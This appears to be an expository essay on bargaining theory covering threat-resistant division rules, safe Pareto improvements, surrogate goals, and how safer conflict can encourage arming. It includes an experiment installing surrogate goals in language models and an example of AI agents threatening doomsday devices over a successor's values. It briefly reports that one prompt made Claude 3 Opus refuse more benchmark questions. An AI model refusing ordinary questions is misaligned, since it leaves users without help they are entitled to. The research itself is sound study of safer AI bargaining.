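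Someone who accepts the CoCo value would reject threat resistance, and the proof gives no independent reason to accept threat resistance. The reason to accept it is the design goal of removing the reward for building threat capacity. The proof shows that a designer who wants threat resistance and accepts the other four premises can divide the gains in only one way. Alice cannot offer Bob a share of the gains as a reward for helping.

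### When both parties can act

With two active parties, the ROSE value averages two hypothetical negotiations. In one, A commits to a strategy, knowing that B will respond by doing what is best for itself. A can then pay B the smallest amount that would persuade it to do what is best for both of them, and keep everything else. For each strategy, A can extract

(greatest joint payoff B could then bring about) − (greatest payoff B could then get for itself)

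Let EA be the largest amount A can extract with any strategy. B can then offer to switch to the best combination of moves in the whole game, let A keep EA, and take what remains. The other negotiation reverses the roles. Averaging the two gives

A's value = M/2 + (EA − EB)/2

and B gets the rest. A strategy can be random, in which case the other party knows the odds but not the outcome. Suppose A has a weapon that would cut B's payoff by the same amount whatever B did. Firing it would lower both terms in the expression for what A can extract, so A would gain nothing.

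The rule also changes the result when nobody has a weapon. In the hot-dog example, vendor 1 can go to the beach and pay vendor 2 to accept the airport. Vendor 2 could make 100 by staying at the beach, so vendor 1 can extract 680 − 100 = 580. If vendor 2 goes to the beach first, it can extract 440 − 300 = 140. The ROSE values are therefore 560 for vendor 1 and 120 for vendor 2, compared with CoCo values of 440 and 240.

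Vendor 2 loses only 20 in sales by moving to the airport, but the move is worth 300 to vendor 1. The ROSE value gives vendor 2 little more than enough to cover its loss. A rule that disregards harm can therefore also disregard the effects of ordinary competition, which benefits the party that would have lost customers.

#### Arms in the running example

Whether the ROSE value discourages arming in the running example depends on when an armed party can attack. Suppose A could attack with or without a deal, and whenever it did, A would gain 10 and B would lose 20. The decision to attack is then a separate game in which only A acts. Its greatest joint payoff is zero, so the ROSE value gives A 10 and B −10. ROSE values add up across independent games, so A gets 60 of the 100 instead of 50. The arms cost 10, so A makes no profit. Under the CoCo value, A would get 65.

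But suppose that A could attack only if the talks failed, so that the no-deal payoffs of 30 and 0 already included the attack. If A went first, it could demand the whole 100, because B would get nothing by refusing. If B went first, it could demand 70 and leave A with 30. The average is 65 for A and 35 for B, the same as under the split-the-surplus rule, so arming is profitable again.

Threat resistance covers a power to destroy that applies equally whatever the other party does. Most weapons that matter in negotiations can be used more selectively, as when A harms B only if B refuses the deal.

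### Threats that depend on the other party's choice

Suppose Alice has 100 and can either keep it all or give Bob 60. Bob may have a weapon. He can choose not to use it, and he loses nothing by firing it.

| Bob's weapon | CoCo value (Bob / Alice) | ROSE value (Bob / Alice) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Does 90 of harm whatever Alice does | 45 / 55 | 0 / 100 |
| Does 900 of harm whatever Alice does | 450 / −350 | 0 / 100 |
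| Does 90 of harm only if Alice keeps the money | 45 / 55 | 30 / 70 |
| Does 900 of harm only if Alice keeps the money | 60 / 40 | 30 / 70 |

The conditional weapon gives Bob an average of 30 under the ROSE value. If he goes first, Alice does best by handing over the 60. If she goes first, she keeps everything. Making the weapon ten times as destructive does not increase his average. If it could do only 40 of harm, Bob would extract 40 when he went first, and his average would be 20.

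Diffractor recognises this limit. A conditional threat still earns a reward, but in proportion to what the threatener gains when the other party gives in. This is a large improvement over the CoCo value, which can reward a weapon without limit. The rule still fails the design target if the weapon costs less than the reward, and Bob would pay up to 30 for this one.

The uniqueness theorem for the CoCo value does not apply here because gaining a new move can make a party worse off. In the example, if Alice could not hand over the money, the conditional weapon would be useless and she would keep 100. Being able to hand it over lowers her ROSE value to 70.

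Diffractor suggests that if both parties became expert at such threats, the result would approach a coin toss over which of them got everything it wanted. A designer can't solve this just by excluding conditional threats, because payoffs alone don't distinguish a penalty from a bonus.

### More parties, and bargains without money

The Shapley value is the usual way to extend a two-party rule to many parties. The parties join a group one at a time in random order, and each receives what it adds on average. Calculating it requires knowing what every possible group is worth against everyone else. Diffractor first calculated each group's worth with the two-party ROSE value, and found that some members could end up with less than they could secure.

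In the counterexample, the residents of a house live with a bomb, which counts as one of the parties. The bomb gets −1 if it does not explode and 0 if it does, while an explosion leaves everyone else with nothing. Any team the bomb joins must bear its loss of 1, so the bomb usually adds −1 to its team, and its average share is only slightly above −1. It would reject this settlement because it could secure 0 by exploding.

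The final version puts the parties in a random order and lets the earlier ones extract gains from the later ones. The last party would do what was best for itself, so the one before it only has to offer it something better, and so on back to the first. Each party claims the amount it adds to what those ahead of it could claim together. Averaging these claims over all orders gives the ROSE value. Diffractor proves that this value gives every party at least what it can secure, treats identical parties alike, and is unaffected by unconditional power to destroy.

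The calculation is demanding because ten parties can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. A designer could sample some of these orders, but Diffractor has no efficient method for solving even one. The ROSE value does not yet have a version for parties with private information, as the CoCo value does.

The rule can work without money. Each agreement on the frontier implies a rate of exchange between the parties' payoffs, which is how much one party must lose for the other to gain a little. A designer can use that rate to convert both payoffs into a common unit and calculate the ROSE value. If that value corresponds to the same agreement, the agreement is a ROSE point. In a simple bargain, this happens when both parties fall short of their best payoffs by the same amount, measured at that rate, so the rule resembles the equal sacrifice rule.

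When only A arms in the land example, a division worth about 54.9 to A and 44.6 to B meets this condition. Arming adds 4.9 to A's payoff if B is unarmed, and about 5.4 if B is armed. Both gains are well below the arming cost of 10, so neither party would arm.

Some games have several ROSE points, so the parties would have to bargain over which to use. Diffractor has also not shown that every game without money has at least one. A general existence theorem requires that a party whose payoff has zero weight at the implied rate still receive something for helping others. The ROSE value fails this condition because the others give only the minimum, so the reward shrinks to zero. For two active parties with money, the value always exists, but Diffractor has not found a proof that it is unique from premises as natural as those used in the simple case.

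### Falling back on an equilibrium

The essay's earlier proposal was to split the surplus over a correlated equilibrium, in which neither party could do better by disobeying a shared signal. When Bob is the only one who can act, this means that if talks fail, he does whatever is best for himself. In the weapon example, the baseline is then 40 and 0, and the shares are 60 and 20 with or without the weapon. An advantage over the ROSE value is that Bob receives half of the gain from helping Alice.

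Its weakness is that a small change in Bob's preferences can greatly change his share. Suppose he came to value firing the weapon at 41 instead of 30. Firing would become his genuine fallback, the baseline would be 41 and −90, and equal division of the surplus would give him 105.5 and Alice −25.5. Under the ROSE value, he would gain only 1. A commenter on the essay raised a similar objection, that the parties would have an extra incentive to change their preferences before bargaining, but did not consider it decisive because parties might misreport their preferences under the other rules too.

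Bob could also profit by destroying a harmless alternative. If he had another move that gave him 41 and Alice 39, that would be his fallback. Since this move already produces the greatest joint payoff, he would get 41. By disabling it, he would return the baseline to 40 for himself and 0 for Alice, which would raise his share to 60. The ROSE value avoids this problem because it satisfies the premise that Bob cannot gain by losing moves.

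When both parties can act, the choice among equilibria can matter as much as the weapons. Suppose two drivers in a game of Chicken get 6 each if both swerve and nothing if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If the fallback lets the first driver go straight, the settlement gives the first driver 8.5 and the second 3.5. The opposite fallback reverses these shares, and a fair traffic light gives each driver 6. The drivers therefore have 5 units to fight over in choosing the fallback, before they discuss the settlement.

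With more parties, the designer must also decide how outsiders would respond to a group that broke away. They might unite against it or act separately, and the essay does not settle which to assume. Another comment suggested basing the fallback on what people actually do when talks fail. This would replace a hypothetical choice with evidence, but it might encourage a party to carry out threats in small disputes, where it has little to lose, to influence the record used in larger ones.

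### Later work

Most later research on such values measures the power to threaten instead of disregarding it. Kohlberg and Neyman extend the idea behind the CoCo value to any number of players. They define a group's threat power as the largest difference it can guarantee between its own total payoff and everyone else's, and give each player an average of the threat powers of the groups it could join. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) applies this approach to games that move through a series of states. *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) considers groups that can impose specified threats on everyone outside them and includes those threats in the conditions for a stable agreement.

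An older alternative, in *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014), gives the higher value to whichever party can secure more alone. If the parties must also waste nothing, and adding a constant to a party's payoffs must add the same constant to its value, this amounts to splitting equally the surplus over what each can secure. Bob can secure 40, and his weapon lowers what Alice can secure to −90, so he would get 105 and she would get −25. This rule rewards the weapon even more than the CoCo value does, because it ignores the 10 that Bob would lose by firing.

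Diffractor has reported another candidate that provably resists conditional threats as well, though much still needed checking. Diffractor's posts since then are on other subjects.

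## Safe Pareto improvements: limiting the damage when talks fail

A division rule produces a settlement only if the parties accept it. They may disagree about which rule is fair, or each may commit to a large demand because it expects the other to give way. If neither gives way, the talks fail and the parties carry out their threats. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) changes how the parties bargain so that such failures do less harm and no party ends up worse off. In the main forms of SPI, each party makes the same demands as before and keeps its bargaining power, so the reward for building threat capacity remains. In the running example, A would still get 65 in a settlement if it alone armed, but the parties would lose less if talks failed.

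The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Tobias Baumann published the first account, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, in 2017. It suggested giving an agent a "meaningless" extra goal so that threats would target that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about.

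### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgment it trusts more than its own. Each commission chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army.

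| Aliceland's choice (payoffs Aliceland / Bobbesia) | Bobbesia: demand, army | Bobbesia: refrain, army | Bobbesia: demand, no army | Bobbesia: refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3 / −3 | 2 / 0 | 5 / −5 | 5 / −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 5 / −5 | 5 / −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5 / 5 | −5 / 5 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5 / 5 | −5 / 5 | 0 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each country does better with an army whatever the other does. Both commissions will therefore raise armies, which leaves the four outcomes in the top left of the table. Each country would like to be the only one to demand the desert, but if both demand it, they fight a war and get −3 each. The parliaments cannot tell which of the four outcomes their commissions will reach.

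The parliaments can improve on this by forbidding their commissions to raise an army and rewarding them as if two unarmed demands were as bad as a war. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices about whether to demand the desert. If one would have demanded it and the other refrained, the countries still get 2 and 0. If both would have demanded it, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3. Each parliament's instructions must apply only if the other parliament gives the same ones, because an unarmed country facing an armed one gets −5.

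The −3 affects only what the commissions earn, but the change would not be safe without it. If each commission earned 1 when both demanded the desert, both would always demand it. A country whose opponent would otherwise have backed down would then get 1 instead of 2.

The size of the improvement depends on how often the countries would have fought. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16. The SPI would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments do not need this estimate to know that neither country will lose from the change.

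DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a more general definition. Let p be the strategies that the parties would have used, and let f be a way of changing them. Then f is an SPI if, for every p under consideration and every party i,

i's payoff under f(p) ≥ i's payoff under p

Many attractive changes fail this test. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers whether to let two people play Chicken or give them $5 each. The answer depends on how they would have played, since a driver who would have gone straight while the other swerved might have won more than $5.

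#### Would the commissions really behave the same way?

Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument relies on two assumptions. The first is that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale on which the players measure their payoffs.

The researcher Vojta Kovarik, whose objection DiGiovanni cites, considers this framing unrealistic because it requires the parties to act in every other respect as if the SPI did not exist. Aliceland's parliament might appoint tougher commissioners once it knew that two demands no longer meant war. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem by taking the commissions as given. That is reasonable when both sides have already chosen their negotiators and told them how they will be paid, but less so for a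 government that expects to use SPIs for decades and will choose all its negotiators with that in mind.

### Surrogate goals

Sometimes only one party has to change its instructions. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two players send robots that need a shared resource. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal it, so robot 2 restricts access, which slows both robots down. Player 1 can forbid its robot to steal, but have it choose between projects as if it could still steal and access were still restricted. Robot 2 can then allow free access, and neither player is worse off.

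A surrogate goal is also a change one party can make to its own agent. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who has an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice announces that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can prepare for such threats by making his agent care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she still loses $100, but Bob is unharmed.

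The agent must concede to the threat of burned money exactly as readily as it would have conceded to the threat of hostile advertisements. If it conceded less readily, Alice would gain more by threatening to run the advertisements and would go back to doing so. If it conceded more readily, Bob would be protected from the advertisements but would give in to Alice more often than before.

Even when the agent treats the two threats alike, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. DiGiovanni describes a way to give her a reason. The agent responds to a harmless threat that would cost Alice c to carry out as it would have responded to an ordinary threat costing her α × c, where α is slightly above 1. If α is 1.05, a threat to burn $100 works as well as a threat to spend $105 on advertisements. Alice can therefore risk less for the same chance of success, and her demands should rise very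 little.

Another option is to make the agent less willing to give in to ordinary threats. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this could backfire if Alice ignored the surrogate goal. She would make her usual threat, the agent would refuse more often, and Bob would suffer more attacks.

Alice must also believe that the agent cares about the burned money, and Bob must know roughly how much she would lose by carrying out each kind of threat. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information as a major obstacle. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) considers uncertainty about these losses, which can include damage to a threatener's reputation. Suppose that burning $100 would also embarrass some threateners, which would be as bad for them as losing another $20. They would switch to the harmless threat only if α were at least 1.2. But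 threateners who felt no embarrassment would then get the effect of a $120 threat for $100. Bob has to choose between leaving some threats aimed at his business and giving other threateners more leverage.

A surrogate goal works only against threats to do harm for leverage, which Elhauge calls contrived threats. If hostile advertisements would win Alice enough customers to pay for themselves, she would run them anyway rather than burn money instead.

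### Simulated conflict

When a party would gain something by fighting, the parties can replace the fight with a harmless procedure that gives the same result. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two parties who hold a lottery for a territory instead of going to war over it. Each party's chance of winning the lottery equals its chance of winning the war. If the territory is worth 100, A would win the war 60 per cent of the time, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 15, the lottery raises A's expected payoff from 45 to 60 and B's from 25 to 40.

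Both parties must still bargain exactly as they would if failure meant a real war. They run the simulation or lottery only if the talks fail, and they must then abide by the result. DiGiovanni mentions single combat and counting coup as historical precedents. Counting coup was a practice among Plains peoples of North America in which a warrior won honour by touching an enemy and getting away.

In the running example, we can suppose that an armed party would seize 10 from the other and destroy another 10 in the process. Under a simulated conflict, the other party hands over the 10 and nobody destroys anything.

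| Who is armed | Payoffs if talks fail and the parties fight (A / B) | Payoffs if talks fail and they simulate the fight (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| A only | 30 / 0 | 30 / 10 |
| B only | 0 / 30 | 10 / 30 |
| Both | 10 / 10 | 20 / 20 |

The parties preserve their bargaining power only if they don't use the new payoffs as the baseline. If only A is armed and the baseline remains 30 and 0, A gets 65 in a split-the-surplus settlement. If the baseline became 30 and 10, A would get only 60, so it would have a reason to refuse the simulation.

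The simulation also recovers only part of what the parties lose by failing to agree. When both are armed, an agreement is worth 100 and a fight leaves them with a total of 20. Simulating the fight raises this total to 40, which is still 60 less than they would get from an agreement.

Simulated conflict requires both sides to agree on an estimate of how the real conflict would go, which may be difficult if each has secret weapons. It also requires a commitment that binds the loser, because a party that expected to win a real war would otherwise be tempted to start one after losing the lottery. DiGiovanni's agenda is mainly about AI systems partly because they may be able to make more credible commitments, for example by handing a task to another system whose instructions outsiders can inspect.

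### Renegotiation programs

Parties can also leave the harmless alternative open until a conflict arises. Each submits a renegotiation program, a set of instructions that a computer can carry out and the other party's program can read. The program works as follows:

1. Check whether the other party has also submitted a renegotiation program. If not, follow the original strategy.
2. If it has, make the same demand as in the original strategy.
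3. If the demands are incompatible, propose one or more outcomes that both parties would prefer to the conflict.
4. If the proposals match, carry out the proposed outcome. If they do not, go ahead with the original conflict.

DiGiovanni illustrates this with two AI agents negotiating over the values they will give to a more powerful successor. Agent A's original strategy is to demand that its own values make up 50 per cent of the successor's, whatever happens. Agent B's is to demand 80 per cent and set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 per cent, so A would refuse and B would set off the device.

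With renegotiation programs, A still demands 50 per cent and B still demands 80 per cent. When these demands clash, both agents propose that each side try to take control without using doomsday devices. Because their proposals match, they do this. They still struggle for power, but the outcome is better for both than if they used the devices.

DiGiovanni calls a change like this demand-preserving, because each agent makes the same demand as under its original strategy. If A's program lowered its demand whenever it met another renegotiation program, B could exploit A by submitting one. If B's program raised its demand instead, A would have a reason not to take part.

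### Why the parties would choose this change

An SPI is better for everyone than the original strategies, but a party might have a third option it prefers. Oesterheld calls this the justification gap. In the Demand Game, the proof compares the altered game only with the original one, not with other instructions the parliaments could give. For example, Aliceland could publicly order its commission to raise an army and demand the desert no matter what. If Bobbesia would back down, Aliceland would get 2, so it might prefer this order to both the original game and the SPI.

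A possible answer, which DiGiovanni attributes to Oesterheld, is that an agent can decide whether to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment. Every other decision is then still open, and if the agent adopts the goal, it will make all its later commitments with that goal in place. This does not help an agent that has already made other commitments.

Another answer is to find a change that improves on any strategy a party might have chosen. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do this for parties that submit programs at the same time. Each party chooses the program that is best for itself given its beliefs, possibly mistaken, about what program the other will submit.

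In the Scheduling Game, two AI assistants try to arrange a meeting between the people they work for. The meeting happens only if both assistants choose the same time slot.

| Slot both choose | Value to person 1 | Value to person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No common slot | 0 | 0 |

Each person may think the other's assistant will probably accept any slot that their own assistant insists on. Both then tell their assistants to insist on their own favourite slot, and they don't meet. Renegotiation programs could then send them to slot 3, which gives each person 1 instead of 0.

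DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding renegotiation to a program never leaves the party that submits it worse off, provided the party is certain the others won't punish it for doing so. The party gets at least as much as its original program would have brought if the other side renegotiates to the same outcome, and exactly that much otherwise.

#### The Pareto meet minimum

The parties must still agree on the same alternative, and each may insist on the one that favours it most. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance selects an outcome from the overlap. No other outcome in the overlap would make one party better off without making the other worse off. A program can also change what it offers depending on the other program's set, because an offer that helps it against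 one opponent may hurt it against another.

One proposed fallback is the Pareto meet minimum, which is the lowest payoff each party receives in any outcome where nobody could gain without someone else losing. A party would get this payoff if it conceded completely. In the Scheduling Game, among these outcomes, person 1 does worst when both people use slot 2, and person 2 does worst when both use slot 1. Each person's lowest payoff is 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is 1 for both.

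Person 1 can reach the fallback by adding every outcome that gives person 2 exactly 1 and person 1 at least 1. These outcomes are slot 3, slot 1 and any random choice between them. Person 2 can likewise add slot 3, slot 2 and any random choice between them. The only outcome both have added is slot 3, where each gets 1. Both still have a chance of getting 3, because each has added only outcomes that give the other no more than the other would get by conceding.

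DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, parties can always choose programs that serve their own interests and guarantee each party at least this payoff. They also show that self-interest cannot guarantee more. A party confident that the other side will eventually concede may be unwilling to replace a breakdown with anything less than its own best outcome.

The guarantee helps most when a breakdown would be worse for a party than surrendering everything. In the running example, each party's worst efficient division leaves it with 0 and gives the other all 100. A fight never leaves either party with less than 0 before subtracting the cost of arms, so the guarantee adds nothing. If the parties had weapons that would leave each at −40 after a breakdown, the guarantee would raise both to 0.

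#### What the guarantee assumes

The parties must know each other's payoffs and be able to read each other's programs, including how those programs would have responded to other programs. Otherwise A could not rule out that B's program had raised its demand because A was willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might make this easier. If a party gave its AI system a surrogate goal and let the system do the bargaining, the other side might need to check only that the goal had changed.

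Each party must also believe that adding the fallback will not make the other bargain harder. The argument is that the fallback gives the other party no more than it could have had anyway. However, DiGiovanni acknowledges a flaw that Lukas Finnveden found in the published program. The program offers the fallback whether or not the opponent becomes more aggressive, so the opponent has little to lose by trying. Offering the fallback only if the opponent does not become more aggressive looks like a simple fix, but DiGiovanni still wants to confirm formally that it works.

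James Faville and Finnveden raise the further problem that agents might set their demands using rough information, such as whether an opponent uses SPIs at all, perhaps because they worry that someone could exploit a more detailed response. An agent that refused to use SPIs could then demand more from every agent that used them, and a careful offer in one program would not prevent this.

The proof also assumes that the parties commit independently, but a real party might announce its commitment first to influence the other. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the main argument does not seem to depend on this assumption, but has not yet checked this precisely. Until someone repairs the published program, the theorem is better evidence that self-interested parties could have reason to avoid the worst conflicts than that they will avoid them.

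### Token games

Few people or governments can show an opponent exactly how they make decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore look for SPIs that rely only on promises others can check afterwards. Courts or the fear of losing a good reputation could enforce such promises. The parties can also bargain for themselves, without a representative whose goals they have altered.

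In a token game, the parties choose words that have no effect of their own, but they have agreed beforehand what each combination will commit them to do. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, two countries dispute part of a sea passage opened by melting ice. Each can claim it by sending its navy or making an announcement. If both make announcements, they eventually share control and get 2 each. If only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other 0. If both send their navies, they fight and get −10 each.

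Each country could also claim the whole passage, including the other's territory, though neither would do so by default. If only one country did this, international outrage would leave it worse off. If both did it and only one used its navy, that country would get 8 and the other −1. Their total of 7 is higher than any total they can reach by disputing only the middle.

Instead of acting immediately, each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. If only one has written "navy", they both claim the whole passage and use a random draw to decide which sends its navy. The country that wrote "navy" has a two-thirds chance of being chosen. On average, it still gets 5, but the other country gets 2 instead of 0.

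The agreement is meant to make every new payoff equal to 0.6 times the old one plus 2. The payoff of 2 each for shared control becomes 3.2 each, and the −10 for war becomes −4, which the countries can produce with an even chance of war or shared control. Multiplying a country's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant does not change which risks it prefers to take, so each country should write down what it would otherwise have done.

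A token game can reduce the damage when both countries choose aggressively, but some risk of war has to remain to preserve these incentives. If the countries replaced war with shared control, writing "navy" would become much safer, and a country might do it when it would otherwise have made an announcement.

#### Payments, burned gains and outside bettors

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets the parties pay each other. In a version of Chicken, the first driver gets 5 and the second gets 1 if only the second swerves. The second driver can also concede in a way that gives the first driver 8 and the second 0, but would never choose this without an agreement. If the first driver promises to pay the second 3 for conceding this way, the first ends up with 5 and the second with 3. The drivers can improve the other outcomes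 in the same proportion, so that a crash costs each of them 2 instead of 9.

A party may have to destroy some of its own gains. In another example, two parties want to improve on an outcome that gives the first party 4 and the second 0. They can reach one that gives them 5 each, but raising the second party's payoff would change the proportions between its outcomes and therefore how it played. The second party therefore commits to destroying the 5 it receives. The result is 5 and 0, which is better for the first party and no worse for the second.

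The parties can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the words they choose, much like insurance. Under mild assumptions, this makes an SPI possible in almost any game in which the parties' total payoff can vary. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that their extensions, especially payments, produced SPIs substantially more often than earlier methods, and larger improvements. These results suggest that money makes an SPI easier to find, but they don't show how often real disputes have the required structure. However, when the parties can pay each other, the classical division rules no longer differ in how sensitive they are to threats.

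### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend a stated sum to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner pays for a directory listing. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same sum instead. A third version contains a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas.

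They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, taught the model to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones.
- A three-step scaffold, meaning a program that calls the model several times, had it detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation.
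- A variant of the scaffold used a model fine-tuned to make the translation.

Each step of the scaffold took place in a separate conversation, so the model that made the final decision saw only an ordinary threat. A model that knew the threat was harmless might be less inclined to give in, and the threatener would then have no reason to use the harmless threat.

Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often a model gave in to surrogate threats after the change with how often it had given in to ordinary threats before. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, with the three-step scaffold close behind. The simple prompt did much worse, and it was the only one of the three that detectably changed how models responded to ordinary threats.

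A model should not start protecting banknotes when nobody is making a threat. Oesterheld and colleagues checked this with another 1,216 scenarios, such as ones in which money might burn in an accident or an art performance. They measured how much each method changed the model's chance of acting to save the money.

| Method | Approximate change in the chance of acting |
|---|---|
| Three-step scaffold | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
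| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

The scaffold and fine-tuning had little or no effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt did not lower GPT-4's scores, but it made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse, mainly because the model refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the scaffold overall because it handles surrogate threats nearly as well as fine-tuning and has fewer side effects.

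In early tests, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues added long instructions to produce more varied and reasonable behaviour, so the models were partly matching a standard that the prompt had created. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, usually on 69 scenarios with 32 held back for testing. GPT-3.5 also refused to translate so many threats that the basic scaffold produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. All the models they tested are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably or be more likely to notice that a threat is harmless.

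The scenarios were simpler than most real disputes because the target could only give in or refuse. A business facing hostile advertisements could also run its own advertisements, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiment also had no threatener who could decide whether to trust the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that later studies measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would test more directly whether a surrogate goal leaves bargaining power unchanged.

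## Whether safer conflict makes arming more attractive

The main forms of SPI keep each party's demands the same and reduce the harm when those demands clash. But parties choose their demands, and the arms behind them, partly according to how much harm a clash would do. If they know beforehand that it will do little harm, they may demand more and arm more. Economists call this moral hazard, as when people who are insured against a loss take less care to avoid it.

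### How a cheaper clash changes demands

Suppose a party can demand 50 or 70 out of 100. Its counterpart will ask for 30 with probability p and for 50 otherwise. A demand of 50 always succeeds. A demand of 70 succeeds if the counterpart asks for 30, and otherwise the demands clash and the party gets c. It does better by demanding 70 when

70p + c(1 − p) > 50

p must exceed 2/3 if a clash means a war that leaves the party with 10, but only 1/5 if it means a safer procedure that leaves the party with 45. A party that thought the two requests equally likely would therefore demand 50 if a clash meant war and 70 if it meant the safer procedure.

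The same reasoning applies to the arms that back a demand. Suppose two parties are dividing 100, and one of them can buy arms for 10. Its counterpart always asks for 50 if the party is unarmed, but if it is armed, the counterpart asks for only 30 seven times in ten. An armed party that demands 70 therefore gets it seven times in ten and ends up in a clash the other three. If a clash leaves it with 10, it averages 52, or 42 after paying for the arms, so it does better to stay unarmed and take 50. If a clash leaves it with 45, it averages 52.5 after paying for the arms, so it does better to arm.

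When both parties reason this way, a milder clash can leave both worse off. Suppose each party makes either a soft or a hard demand. If both demands are soft, each party gets 50. If only one is hard, the party making it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both are hard, the parties clash. The table shows the equilibrium in which both parties use the same strategy.

| Payoff to each from a clash | Chance that a party makes a hard demand | Chance of a clash | Average payoff |
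|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 25% | 40 |
| 20 | 67% | 44% | 36.7 |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 30 |
| 45 | 100% | 100% | 45 |

When the payoff from a clash rises from 10 to 20, each party's average payoff falls by 3.3, because clashes become much more common. The parties are better off only if a clash leaves each of them with more than 40.

### Peace talks and hidden arms

*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) found a similar effect in a model of peace talks. Two parties dispute a prize. Each secretly decides whether to arm, and then both announce demands. If the demands are incompatible, the parties go to war, which destroys part of the prize and favours the better-armed side.

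Suppose the prize is worth 100, a war reduces it to 80, and arms cost 9. An armed party beats an unarmed one 80 per cent of the time, and equally armed parties have even odds. An armed party expects 64 from fighting an unarmed one, so it demands 64. An unarmed party does not know whether its opponent is armed, so it demands only 36 to avoid a war. Two unarmed parties divide the unclaimed remainder equally, and each gets 50. Two armed parties fight, and each expects 40.

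Arming raises a party's payoff from 50 to 64 if its opponent is unarmed, a gain of 14, but only from 36 to 40 if its opponent is armed, a gain of 4. Since arms cost 9, a party is indifferent between arming and not arming when its opponent is armed half of the time. In equilibrium, each party arms half of the time, and war breaks out in a quarter of disputes.

Now suppose the parties can tell each other how strong they are before they make their demands, and that two armed parties then agree to split the prize equally one time in ten. If the parties armed as often as before, the chance of war would fall from 25 to 22.5 per cent. But an armed party that settles with an armed opponent gets 50 instead of 40, which makes arming more attractive. The parties therefore arm more often, until an armed party again has an even chance of having to fight. This happens when each arms 56 per cent of the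 time, and the chance of war is then 28 per cent.

Meirowitz and colleagues prove that, in their model, direct talks that make peace more likely at any given level of arming always raise both arming and the overall chance of war. The proof covers only a middle range of arming costs, about 8.2 to 9.9 in this example, so it is better evidence that such talks can backfire than that they usually do.

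#### What a mediator does differently

A mediator can avoid this problem without money, troops or any information of its own. Each party tells the mediator in confidence whether it is armed, and the mediator then proposes a settlement or abandons the talks. In the example, the best plan for the mediator works as follows:

- If neither party is armed, propose 50 each.
- If one is armed, usually propose 64 for that party and 36 for the other, but propose 50 each about 9 per cent of the time.
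- If both are armed, propose 50 each about 16 per cent of the time. Otherwise abandon the talks, which leads to war.

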